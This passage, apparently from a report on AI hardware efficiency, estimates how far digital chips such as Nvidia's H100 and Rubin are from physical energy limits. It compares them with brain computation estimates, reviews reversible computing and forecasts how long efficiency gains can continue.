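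| Wire capacitance | 4.4 × 10^15 | 14 × 10^15 |

The number of switches matters most because it has the widest range and multiplies both terms. It depends on how far designers can cut overhead, which is still tenfold even in a successful AI chip like the H100.

The voltage is more doubtful. Current chips run at around 0.7 volts. Circuit studies cited by Ho and colleagues found that a multiplier uses the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, it runs so slowly that its transistors leak more energy than the lower voltage saves. Another source they cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 is needed to limit leakage and 0.3 to drive enough current. At 0.5 volts, the middle case falls from 9 × 10^15 to 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

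Taken together, the wire assumptions are optimistic. The capacitance of a metre of wire has stayed at about 200 picofarads since at least 2007, and the roadmap projects no improvement for 15 years. If capacitance, wire length and voltage all take the roadmap's values, the middle case with 300 switches gives only 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/J at 4 bits, a twentieth of the headline estimate. So most of the 200-fold headroom depends on better wires and voltages than the roadmap projects.

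### What the estimate leaves out

Omitting leakage matters little at normal voltages. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion modern transistors, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin, would leak about 0.01 watts in total. The same number of transistors of an older, flat design would leak about 520 watts, most of the H100's power budget.

The model also leaves out memory, which is a much bigger omission. It counts only short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit. Reading a 4-bit weight from HBM takes about 20 pJ at the 5 pJ per bit used earlier, while a MAC at the estimated limit takes 0.43 fJ. The chip would have to use each weight about 47,000 times per read before the arithmetic used as much energy as the memory, and a language model decoding for one user uses it once. The factor of 207 also comes from comparing bare arithmetic with the H100's full 700 watts, which include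 its memory and its links to other chips. To reach the limit, engineers would have to cut the energy used by memory and links by the same factor.

Ho and colleagues also exclude analog circuits, computing inside memory and optical connections. Their figure is a limit for conventional digital processors, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from the hardware described in the previous section.

### The baseline in 2026

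Nvidia's Rubin GPU, now in full production, is a better reference than the H100. Nvidia rates it at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second without skipping zeros, 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 4 quadrillion at 16 bits. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that operators can run it at 1,800 watts, Nvidia's most efficient setting, or at 2,300 watts for the highest speed.

| Number format | H100 (trillion FLOP/J) | Rubin (trillion FLOP/J) | Estimated limit (trillion FLOP/J) | Headroom over Rubin |
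|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 1.7 to 2.2 | 290 | 130 to 170 |
| 8-bit | 2.9 | 7.6 to 9.7 | 1,200 | 120 to 155 |
| 4-bit | – | 15 to 19 | 4,700 | 240 to 310 |

The higher efficiencies assume that Rubin keeps its full speed at 1,800 watts, which it probably doesn't.

Rubin is closer to the physical limits than the H100, but how much closer depends on the number format. At 8 bits, the remaining room for improvement in energy efficiency fell from a factor of about 410 for the H100 to 155 or less for Rubin. At 16 bits, it fell only from 207 to between 130 and 170, because Nvidia doubled the width of the matrix units only for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin is about as efficient as Meta's MTIA chip, which Rahman listed at 2.1 trillion FLOP/J in 2024.

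The 4-bit headroom looks largest partly because the model assumes a square law, so that going from 8 to 4 bits gives a fourfold gain, whereas Rubin's speed only doubles. With the roadmap's wires and voltage, the 4-bit headroom over Rubin is about 12 to 16 times, which is close to the tenfold improvement Dally expects from better hardware.

Cooling and other equipment add relatively little to the chips' energy use. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs with a combined 4-bit peak of 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second, or 14 trillion operations per joule for the whole site. But that leaves 2,500 watts per GPU to cover everything, barely more than the GPU's own maximum, so the GPUs probably can't all run at peak speed at once.

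### The claim that silicon stops at 100 femtojoules

Other writers think today's chips are much closer to the limit. Katti and colleagues write that current systems are approaching an energy floor for CMOS of around 100 fJ per operation, citing Ho and colleagues and a short commentary by Marinella and Agarwal, *Efficient reservoir computing with memristors* (2019).

Ho and colleagues put the limit at 3.4 fJ for a 16-bit operation and 0.2 fJ for a 4-bit operation. Their paper also lists about 150 fJ for a 16-bit operation, but that figure is the energy use of present-day chips, not a physical limit.

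Current hardware also uses less than 100 fJ per operation. Rubin uses 51 to 66 fJ per 4-bit operation at its peak, including memory and control, and the 4-bit multiply-add that Dally described takes about 10 fJ. Katti and colleagues' own chip comparison lists Intel's Loihi 2, a digital CMOS chip, at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 fJ each.

The 100 fJ figure makes more sense as an estimate for whole computers working with longer numbers. Katti and colleagues give it at the end of a history of the energy per useful computation in complete machines, from 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules in Google's TPU. *A survey of Emerging Beyond CMOS Devices and Architectures* (Agarwal, 2020) charts much the same history. A complete machine has to fetch its data as well as compute, and Rubin still needs 450 to 575 fJ for a 16-bit operation. Even Ho and colleagues' model gives about 55 fJ for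 a 64-bit operation, if the square law holds that far. So 100 fJ may be a reasonable floor for scientific computing in 64-bit numbers, but applying it to neural networks leads to the mistaken conclusion that progress has already ended.

Statements about thermodynamic limits are ambiguous in the same way. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, by DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, says the computers of its day used only 100 to 10,000 times kT per operation. "Operation" here presumably means a single logic step, since one of Rubin's 4-bit operations uses more than 12 million kT.

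### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle use less energy than the bound. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how such a computer could still do useful work. According to Works in Progress, it calculates the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards to its starting state, which recovers the energy. Each step must therefore be reversible. Replacing 3 and 5 with 8 can't be undone, but replacing them with 3 and 8 can, because subtracting 3 from 8 gives back the 5. The backward run at least doubles the number of steps, so each step has to lose less than half as much energy for the method to save any.

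The electrical counterpart is adiabatic charging. Connecting a wire of capacitance C and resistance R to a fixed voltage V and later draining it loses CV² in total, however small R is. If the supply instead raises its voltage gradually over a time t much longer than RC, and lowers it just as gradually, the loss is about 2 × (RC/t) × CV². With ramps lasting 20 RC, that is a tenth as much. Ho and colleagues assume that a chip loses the full CV², so adiabatic circuits could in principle go below their limit.

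The drawback is that these circuits must run slowly to save energy. Their energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to the clock rate (DeBenedictis, 2014, *A different way to formulate computing*). Running ten times slower saves 90% of the energy, but it takes ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Buying nine more chips for $270,000 to save $2,700 of electricity would make no sense. The trade looks better for an operator who can't get more power at any price, or if chips become much cheaper.

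Engineers have known this for decades. Michael Frank built reversible test circuits at MIT in the 1990s after worrying about how much energy AI would need, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). The missing part was a power supply that could take the energy back and reuse it. Vaire, a London start-up, put one on a chip called Ice River, where a resonator passes energy back and forth. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares this to a swinging pendulum.

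The measured savings from reversible computing are small so far. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 MHz on a 22 nm process. If these factors compare the energy used with and without recovery, the capacitors used 44% less and the adder 29% less. These savings fit the figure of about 30% in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. They also fit Vaire's earlier claim that its components could halve the electricity for many computations, which nobody had independently verified when Kahn (2025) reported it. Only the adder does logic, and its factor of 1.41 is less than half the threefold saving that Dally credits to moving from 28 nm to 4 nm.

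Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company kept the first chip's logic simple and unoptimised while it worked on the resonator, and that the second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area. Vaire's road map includes a 4,000-fold improvement, probably 10 to 15 years away, according to Fanatical Futurist (2025). In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) described a promising component that still needed further demonstrators.

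## Does the brain show that much more efficient hardware is possible?

The brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of an H100's rated power. Mead used this contrast in 1990 to argue that computers could become vastly more efficient, and Riaz (2026), in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, makes a similar case for neuromorphic chips today. The argument goes like this:

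1. The brain uses about 20 watts.
2. It performs some number of operations per second, N.
3. N divided by 20 is far more operations per joule than any chip achieves.
4. Therefore much more efficient hardware is possible.

The brain's power use is fairly well known, at about 20 watts, although some writers use 10. Counting the whole body, which feeds and cools the brain and uses about 100 watts at rest, would make the brain look five times less efficient. These choices matter much less than N, which nobody can measure and for which published estimates span several powers of ten.

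### Counting the brain's operations

The most commonly cited estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do.

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on his preferred figures each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second, so spikes arrive at synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times per second. A simple model of each arrival's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, gives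 the same range. He expects the compute for learning and the brain's other forms of signalling to fit within it too.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from tasks that computers can already do. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images per second that people can recognise. If matching human vision takes 100 times more, and recognising images uses 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, the whole brain would come to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up".

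| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Count signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up from the retina | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Scale up from image recognition | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Compare communication capacity with that of computers | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |
| Most operations that Landauer's bound allows on 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 |

The last row assumes that each operation erases one bit. With today's multiplier designs, the same bound would allow only about 10^19 operations per second.

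In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warns that the science is far from settled. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons, since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

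### Dividing by 20 watts

The table compares Carlsmith's range with the H100 (1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J), Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU, and the previous section's estimated limit for conventional silicon.

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Brain's efficiency (FLOP/J) | Compared with H100, 16-bit | Compared with Rubin, 8-bit | Compared with silicon limit, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.36 times | 0.05 to 0.07 times | 0.002 times |
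| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 36 times | 5 to 7 times | 0.17 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,600 times | 500 to 700 times | 17 times |

The brain could therefore be anywhere from a third as efficient as an H100 to 3,600 times as efficient. The comparison also depends on the number format, because synapses are probably less precise than 16-bit numbers. At the central estimate, the brain is only about three times as efficient as Rubin is in 4-bit arithmetic.

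The last column weakens the argument further. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain is less efficient than the estimated limit for ordinary silicon, so it doesn't show that hardware can improve more than the silicon model already allows. It does still show that its own level of efficiency is physically possible, which is useful because the silicon limit depends on wires and voltages that nobody has achieved. The brain would show that some physical system can beat the limit for conventional digital chips only if its computation were near the top of Carlsmith's range.

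The division also misuses Carlsmith's numbers. He estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and the smallest sufficient number could be lower than all his estimates. He likens asking what is "equivalent" to a brain to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. If 10^13 FLOP/s were enough for a chip to match a person, the brain's apparent lead over the H100 would vanish, regardless of what the brain's synapses do.

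### Estimates since 2020

Newer estimates have not narrowed the range. *More than MACs* (2025) counts each spike arriving at a synapse as one operation. Assuming 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, an average of 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts, it estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. The B200 reaches 4.5 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, so the gap per operation may look nearly closed. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses higher figures for the brain and a sustained 10^12 FLOP/J for current AI hardware, and estimates that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times more efficient.

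*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the brain at 10^18 FLOP/s, ten times the top of Carlsmith's main range. Ma and Guo (2025) estimate an even higher rate in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, using a theory in which neurons group into spheres. They calculate that the brain reaches up to 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows.

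| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| *More than MACs* | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^15 to 10^17 | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 |
| *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* | 10^18 | 4 × 10^16 |
| Ma and Guo | 6 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of nearly 100,000, mostly because they are based on counting different things. The low figures come from counting spikes at synapses, which neuroscientists can at least roughly measure, so these figures deserve more weight than those that rest on a new theory of how the brain is organised. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) reviews the difficulties of translating brain activity into FLOP/s and then simply adopts Carlsmith's 10^15.

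### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

In the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that the brain is about 30 times more energy-efficient than a GPU, because it does roughly the same computation on 10 watts instead of 300. But he argues that a conventional computer of the brain's size and power could hardly do better than the brain. He was arguing against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had put the brain's efficiency about a million times below the thermodynamic limit. If Cannell is right, hardware would have little room left to improve by the time machines were as capable as people, which makes a sudden leap far beyond human ability less likely.

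Cannell's calculation starts with the energy needed to send bits along wires. A bit held with an energy of 1 electronvolt (eV, about 1.6 × 10^-19 joules) almost never flips by accident, while one held with 0.1 eV flips about 1% of the time. He treats a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron, and assumes that passing a bit from one tile to the next uses up the energy holding it. This gives about 100 femtojoules (fJ) per bit per millimetre, or 10 fJ at low voltage with error correction. Wires on real chips use about the same amount. By his figures, the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, and each stretch carries roughly 10 bits per second, so the wiring would need 0.1 to 1 watt.

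Cannell treats each spike arriving at a synapse as an analog multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision. The signal is made of separate charges, and the random variation in their number grows as the square root of the total. A synapse therefore needs around 256 × 256, or 65,000, charges to tell 256 levels apart, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. He notes that about this many ions cross the membrane during a typical synaptic signal. At nearly 0.1 eV per charge, one operation takes about 1 fJ, and 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second take 0.1 to 1 watt.

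By his numbers, the brain's wires and synapses together need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. The brain uses 10 watts, or 5 to 50 times that minimum, which he described as within a factor of ten or so. He also thought that GPUs were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limits, and that researchers mainly lacked the brain's algorithms. He wrote that with those algorithms, people could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in roughly a month, and that better software and neuromorphic hardware could later cut its power use to about 10 watts.

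### Do wires have a minimum energy?

Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, rejects the tile picture. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy per millimetre. In practice, the energy a chip wire loses is proportional to the square of its voltage. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the electrical noise in a wire. Running the wires at the lower voltage would cut this loss about 500,000-fold, which Byrnes rounds to a million.

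To do this, engineers would need a tiny voltage converter beside every transistor, or a new switch that works at a millivolt or so, such as a mechanical contact. Byrnes, a physicist, thinks some of these ideas are sound in principle but doubts that they will reach commercial chips soon. He also explains that Cannell's figure looks right because an ordinary chip wire at 500 millivolts uses around 11 fJ per bit per millimetre, which happens to be close to the bottom of Cannell's range.

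Another critic, writing as spxtr, gave a counterexample using a manufacturer's data for a thick coaxial cable. Over 100 metres, the cable loses 0.906 watts of a 1-watt signal as heat and can in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure.

Cannell replied that he meant wires packed as tightly as possible, and that he regretted calling the limit fundamental. A coaxial cable saves energy by taking up more space. So do thick insulated nerve fibres, which use perhaps a twentieth as much energy per bit as the thinnest fibres. He thinks it significant that evolution and chip engineers ended up with similar trade-offs. But a commenter traced his tile model to papers by Cavin, Zhirnov and colleagues, where the energy per tile comes from copying a switch's output to several neighbouring switches on a chip of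 maximum density. The model wasn't meant to describe a signal travelling along a wire.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel organised a prize for the best criticisms and gave awards to Byrnes, spxtr, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the silicon estimate in the previous section. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* he says he was sympathetic to Cannell but became much more sceptical, and he calls the tile model "likely invalid", though he judged as a layman. Cannell's wire figure is best read as a fair description of what engineers and evolution have achieved, not as a limit on what they could achieve.

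### How precise is a synapse?

DaemonicSigil, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objects that a computer doesn't have to multiply with analog signals. Cannell's 8-bit analog multiplication needs about 6,000 eV. A digital one has to erase at most 16 bits, for which Landauer's principle requires only 0.32 eV. Cannell answered that a real multiplier contains many switches and wires, and that his limit covers only conventional computers, not reversible ones.

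The silicon estimate supports Cannell here. It puts the minimum energy of an 8-bit multiply-accumulate at about 1.7 fJ, or 10,000 eV, so the best conventional digital chip would be no more efficient than a synapse is by his estimate. DaemonicSigil's figure requires hardware much closer to the thermodynamic bound than the silicon estimate allows.

Cannell's choice of 8 bits is more doubtful. He took it partly from research on training neural networks, and the measurements he cites for real synapses, from the hippocampus, average around 5 bits. At 5 bits, a synapse has to distinguish only 32 levels, which takes about 1,000 charges and 64 times less energy at minimum than at 8 bits. Cannell replies that synapses vary in size and that the few precise ones account for most of the total energy. If he is wrong, synapses need almost no power, and his case that the brain is near a limit depends almost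 entirely on the disputed wires.

Physicists whom Carlsmith consulted also doubted that the brain is near the thermodynamic limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel says the brain is very unlikely to be near it, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

### Is a synaptic event worth one MAC?

Cannell counts each spike at a synapse as one to ten low-precision operations, and Carlsmith allows up to 100. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks even one operation per spike may be too many. He prefers an estimate of 10^13 to 10^14 events per second, because he traces the figure of 10^15 synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and some generous rounding. He also cites a model in which much of what a neuron's branches do amounts to simple AND and OR operations.

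Byrnes argues more broadly that copying a machine's parts takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them. In a 2025 update, he gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A programmer who wanted a perfect software copy struggled to run it on a 3-gigahertz PC, while imperfect copies had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that reimplementing the brain's algorithms sensibly could save a factor of about 100 compared with simulating neurons. He doesn't justify the number, and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

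Cannell replied in the comments that 10^14 events per second is a reasonable middle estimate, but that these events are sparse. A GPU reaches its peak speed only on dense matrices, so running a brain-like network on one would require a rated speed far above 10^14 FLOP/s.

At 10^14 events per second and 20 watts, the brain uses 200 fJ per event. Rubin at its peak uses about the same for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate, 206 to 263 fJ, but that assumes the weight is already on the chip. Reading a one-byte weight from HBM takes about 40,000 fJ, 200 times as much as the brain uses for the whole event.

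Cannell makes the same point for a brain-sized network. Reading 10^15 bits of weights across 3 centimetres would take about 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts at 100 passes per second. The brain keeps its weights in its synapses and sends only the neurons' outputs over long distances, and he estimates that there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights. This suggests that the brain's advantage over AI chips comes mainly from where it stores its weights. Near-memory and analog chips are designed to gain the same advantage, and batching recovers part of it on GPUs.

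### Equal FLOP counts don't mean equal ability

Even a reliable value for N would not show what a computer with the same speed could do. When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 GPU, which cost about $10,000, already reached up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached 4 × 10^17, above his main range. Neither could do what a person does, because nobody had the software.

Memory is a separate requirement. If each of 10^14 synapses stores 5 bits, the brain holds about 60 terabytes, far more than any single GPU holds. Byrnes argues that most of this is redundant. He first put the useful information in an adult brain at 10 gigabytes or less, then raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised thousands of books. Cannell objects that compressing the information would increase the computation needed to use it.

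The amount of computation also depends on the task. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that playing chess far better than a person takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes estimates that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Evolution didn't shape the human brain for chess, and perhaps not much for science or programming either. A machine built for one of these jobs might need much less than 10^15 FLOP/s, and a badly designed one might need much more.

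### A structure that silicon may not be able to copy

The brain saves energy partly by being slow. Its neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second and its signals travel at up to 100 metres per second, both around a million times slower than in a computer. On average, each synapse handles one spike per second or fewer, so the brain needs an enormous number of them. A GPU has far fewer multipliers and uses each one more than a billion times per second.

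A silicon chip could also run slowly, with every weight stored beside its own arithmetic, but matching the brain would require space for 10^14 weights. IBM's NorthPole holds 384 million 4-bit weights, so storing that many would take about 260,000 chips. As with reversible circuits, running slowly is worthwhile only if the extra devices are cheap. The body grows synapses from food, but chipmakers have to pattern every device onto expensive silicon.

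Heat limits how dense and fast hardware can be. Blood cools the brain throughout its volume, and the brain gives off about 1,000 watts per square metre of surface. An H100 gives off nearly 900 times as much per square metre, but it is a flat chip that engineers can cool directly. Cannell calculates that a brain-like device running 1,000 times faster than the brain would draw 10 kilowatts, and stacking such circuits in three dimensions would make their heat hard to remove.

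Energy efficiency also matters much less to chip buyers than it did in the brain's evolution. One reader of Cannell's essay compared brains to birds, which fly efficiently per calorie, and computers to aircraft, which became useful by burning cheap fuel. Byrnes argued similarly in the prize discussion that an AI server using 1,000 times the brain's power would still be affordable if it performed as well as a person. Such a server would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

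## Can better architecture sustain progress after transistor scaling slows?

The computation in AI companies' largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Most of that growth came from higher spending. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has lately risen 1.49-fold a year, and the two multiply to about 5.2. Better and cheaper chips therefore supplied about a quarter of the growth, counted in doublings. Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long, so better chips will matter more once it levels off.

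### How fast the best chips are improving

The energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs has historically risen about 40% a year, which doubles it every two years (Rahman, October 2024). Comparing Nvidia's Rubin GPU with the H100, which came out four years earlier, gives a rough check on that rate.

| Comparison of peak operations per joule | Gain from H100 to Rubin | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
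| 16-bit numbers on both | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 5 to 12% |
| 8-bit numbers on both | 2.6 to 3.3 times | 27 to 35% |
| 8-bit on the H100, 4-bit on Rubin | 5.2 to 6.6 times | 51 to 60% |

The 40% trend has held only for developers who could move to number formats with fewer bits. Progress has been slow for anyone who still needs 16 bits.

OpenAI's data centres give a second check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the company tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Computation per watt therefore grew by about a third a year, a little below 40%, as expected for a fleet that still contains older chips.

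Price-performance has risen faster. Epoch AI divided the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, and found growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36 to 66%). Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 37 times as cost-effective, which also works out to 49% a year over nine years.

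This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second therefore scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations. Because the score leaves out the speed gained by using shorter numbers, the figure of 49% a year understates the gain for a developer who switches from 8 bits to 4.

However, prices reflect more than technology. In these data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but its listed price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margins, price-performance would jump without any improvement in the chips, but that gain could happen only once.

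### Counting memory as well

Peak arithmetic does not measure memory, which limits much of the work that AI agents do. Li's inference index for Epoch AI includes memory and the links between chips. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* explains why the index grew so much faster than peak 8-bit arithmetic in the year to mid-2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak arithmetic but about 73% of its capacity for agents.

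Much of that was a one-time jump. On the index, a GB300 does eight times the work of an H200, but Rubin does only about 2.2 times the work of a GB300. The newer chips also draw more power. Nvidia rates the H200 at 700 watts and the GB300 at about 1,400, so the eightfold gain is about fourfold per watt. Rubin draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, so it does 1.3 to 1.7 times as much work per watt as the GB300. That step took little more than a year, so the gain is roughly in line with the 40% trend.

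Nvidia's own figures for the same step are much larger.

| Gain from GB300 to Rubin | Factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training speed per GPU | Up to 2 | MLPerf result |
| Capacity for agents per GPU | About 2.2 | Li's calculation |
| Agents' throughput per watt at equal response speed | Over 10 | Preliminary MLPerf result |
| Agents' throughput per megawatt | Up to 30 | Nvidia's own test |

ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports the training result and the preliminary one. The factor of 30 comes from an Nvidia blog post, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), and Nvidia measured it on recorded sessions of coding agents. The larger numbers probably apply to users who want very fast answers. A GB300 near its top speed per user can serve only a few people at once, so a faster system beats it by a wide margin there,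 much as NorthPole beat an H100 serving one request at a time. The smaller numbers are a better guide to how much computation a given power supply will support.

Epoch AI also tracks the total bandwidth of the high-bandwidth memory shipped in AI chips, which has grown 4.1-fold a year. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this statistic misses chips that keep their data in on-chip memory. Groq's chip counts as zero because it has no high-bandwidth memory, yet it moves data at 150 TB/s.

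### What manufacturing still contributes

TSMC, which makes most leading AI chips, began volume production of its 2 nm process in late 2025, three years after 3 nm. TSMC says a 2 nm circuit uses 25 to 30% less power than a 3 nm one at the same speed. This makes it 1.33 to 1.43 times as energy-efficient, a gain of 10 to 13% a year. Dally attributes a threefold gain in Nvidia's chips over twelve years to manufacturing, or about 10% a year. TSMC expects a similar improvement from its next full generation, planned for 2028.

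So transistors are still improving, but they contribute only about 10% a year to the 40% annual gain in efficiency. The rest came from shorter numbers, better instructions and other design changes, which added about 27% a year (the two rates compound to 40%). If manufacturing stopped improving and designers kept up their pace, efficiency would still double about every three years. Whether they can keep up that pace depends on how much room for improvement remains in the designs.

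On-chip memory has nearly stopped shrinking. In the mainstream version of TSMC's 3 nm process, a memory cell takes up the same area as it did at 5 nm. It shrank again at 2 nm, but by far less than in earlier generations, when designers could expect twice as much memory in the same space. This hurts designs that save energy by keeping weights on the chip.

Tesla's Dojo D1 training chip had 440 MB of on-chip memory, and a tile of 25 such chips held 11 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* reports that its successor, Dojo 3, will use stacked high-bandwidth memory instead.

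External memory has also lagged behind computing speed. In an older study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, computing speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, speed grows 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth a little over fivefold. Blackwell temporarily narrowed the gap, but designers will have to spend much of their effort just keeping memory from limiting computing speed.

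### Turning headroom into years

If efficiency improves at a steady rate g, a headroom factor H lasts ln H / ln(1 + g) years.

| Headroom | Years at 40% a year | Years at 27% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 50 | 12 | 16 |
| 200 | 16 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 29 |

The factor of 10 is Dally's guess at what better sparsity, number formats and data movement could still add. It assumes ordinary silicon and no breakthrough in wires or voltages. At 40% a year, those gains would run out around 2033.

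The H100 is an estimated factor of 200 from the limit of conventional digital silicon. That estimate assumes better voltages and wires than the industry's roadmap projects, and equal gains in memory and links. The 120- to 170-fold gain that remains beyond Rubin at 8 and 16 bits would sustain progress for 14 or 15 years. With the roadmap's wires and voltages, only a 12- to 16-fold gain remains at 4 bits. Architecture alone therefore has roughly a factor of ten left, and most of the larger gain depends on transistor and wire improvements, which are slowing down.

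Progress would probably also slow before reaching either limit, because designers make the easiest savings first, as they already have with number formats and instruction overhead. Many of the remaining ways to save energy, such as lowering the voltage, require more silicon for the same work, and silicon costs about ten times as much as the electricity to run it.

To see what a gradual slowdown would do, suppose that the yearly rate of improvement starts at 40% and falls in proportion to the doublings that remain. When half of them are gone, improvement is half as fast. The total gain after t years is then

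H^(1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where τ is the time that the headroom would have lasted at a steady 40%, so 6.8 years for a factor of 10 and 15.7 years for 200.

| Years from now | Gain with no limit | Gain with 200-fold headroom | Gain with tenfold headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 29 | 12 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 840 | 45 | 8.8 |

The shape of the slowdown is an assumption, and real progress comes in jumps. But the table suggests that the amount of headroom hardly matters for a forecast that ends in 2031, since the two limited cases differ by less than a factor of 1.3 after five years, though they differ by a factor of five after twenty.

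### Who can afford a new kind of chip

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth explained the economics in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). For decades, general-purpose processors improved so fast that specialised ones were a bad investment. Sales to millions of users paid for the next generation, which attracted more users. Once CPU improvement slowed, buyers with suitable programs switched to specialised chips, leaving fewer CPU users to share the cost of further improvement.

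A specialised chip keeps its lead longer when the CPUs it competes with improve more slowly. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that single-thread CPU performance grew 52% a year in the 1980s but 3% a year by 2018.

| Rival | Improvement per year | How long a tenfold lead lasts | How long a twofold lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU in the 1980s | 52% | 5.5 years | 1.7 years |
| CPU in 2018 | 3% | 78 years | 23 years |
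| Leading AI chip now | 40% | 6.8 years | 2.1 years |

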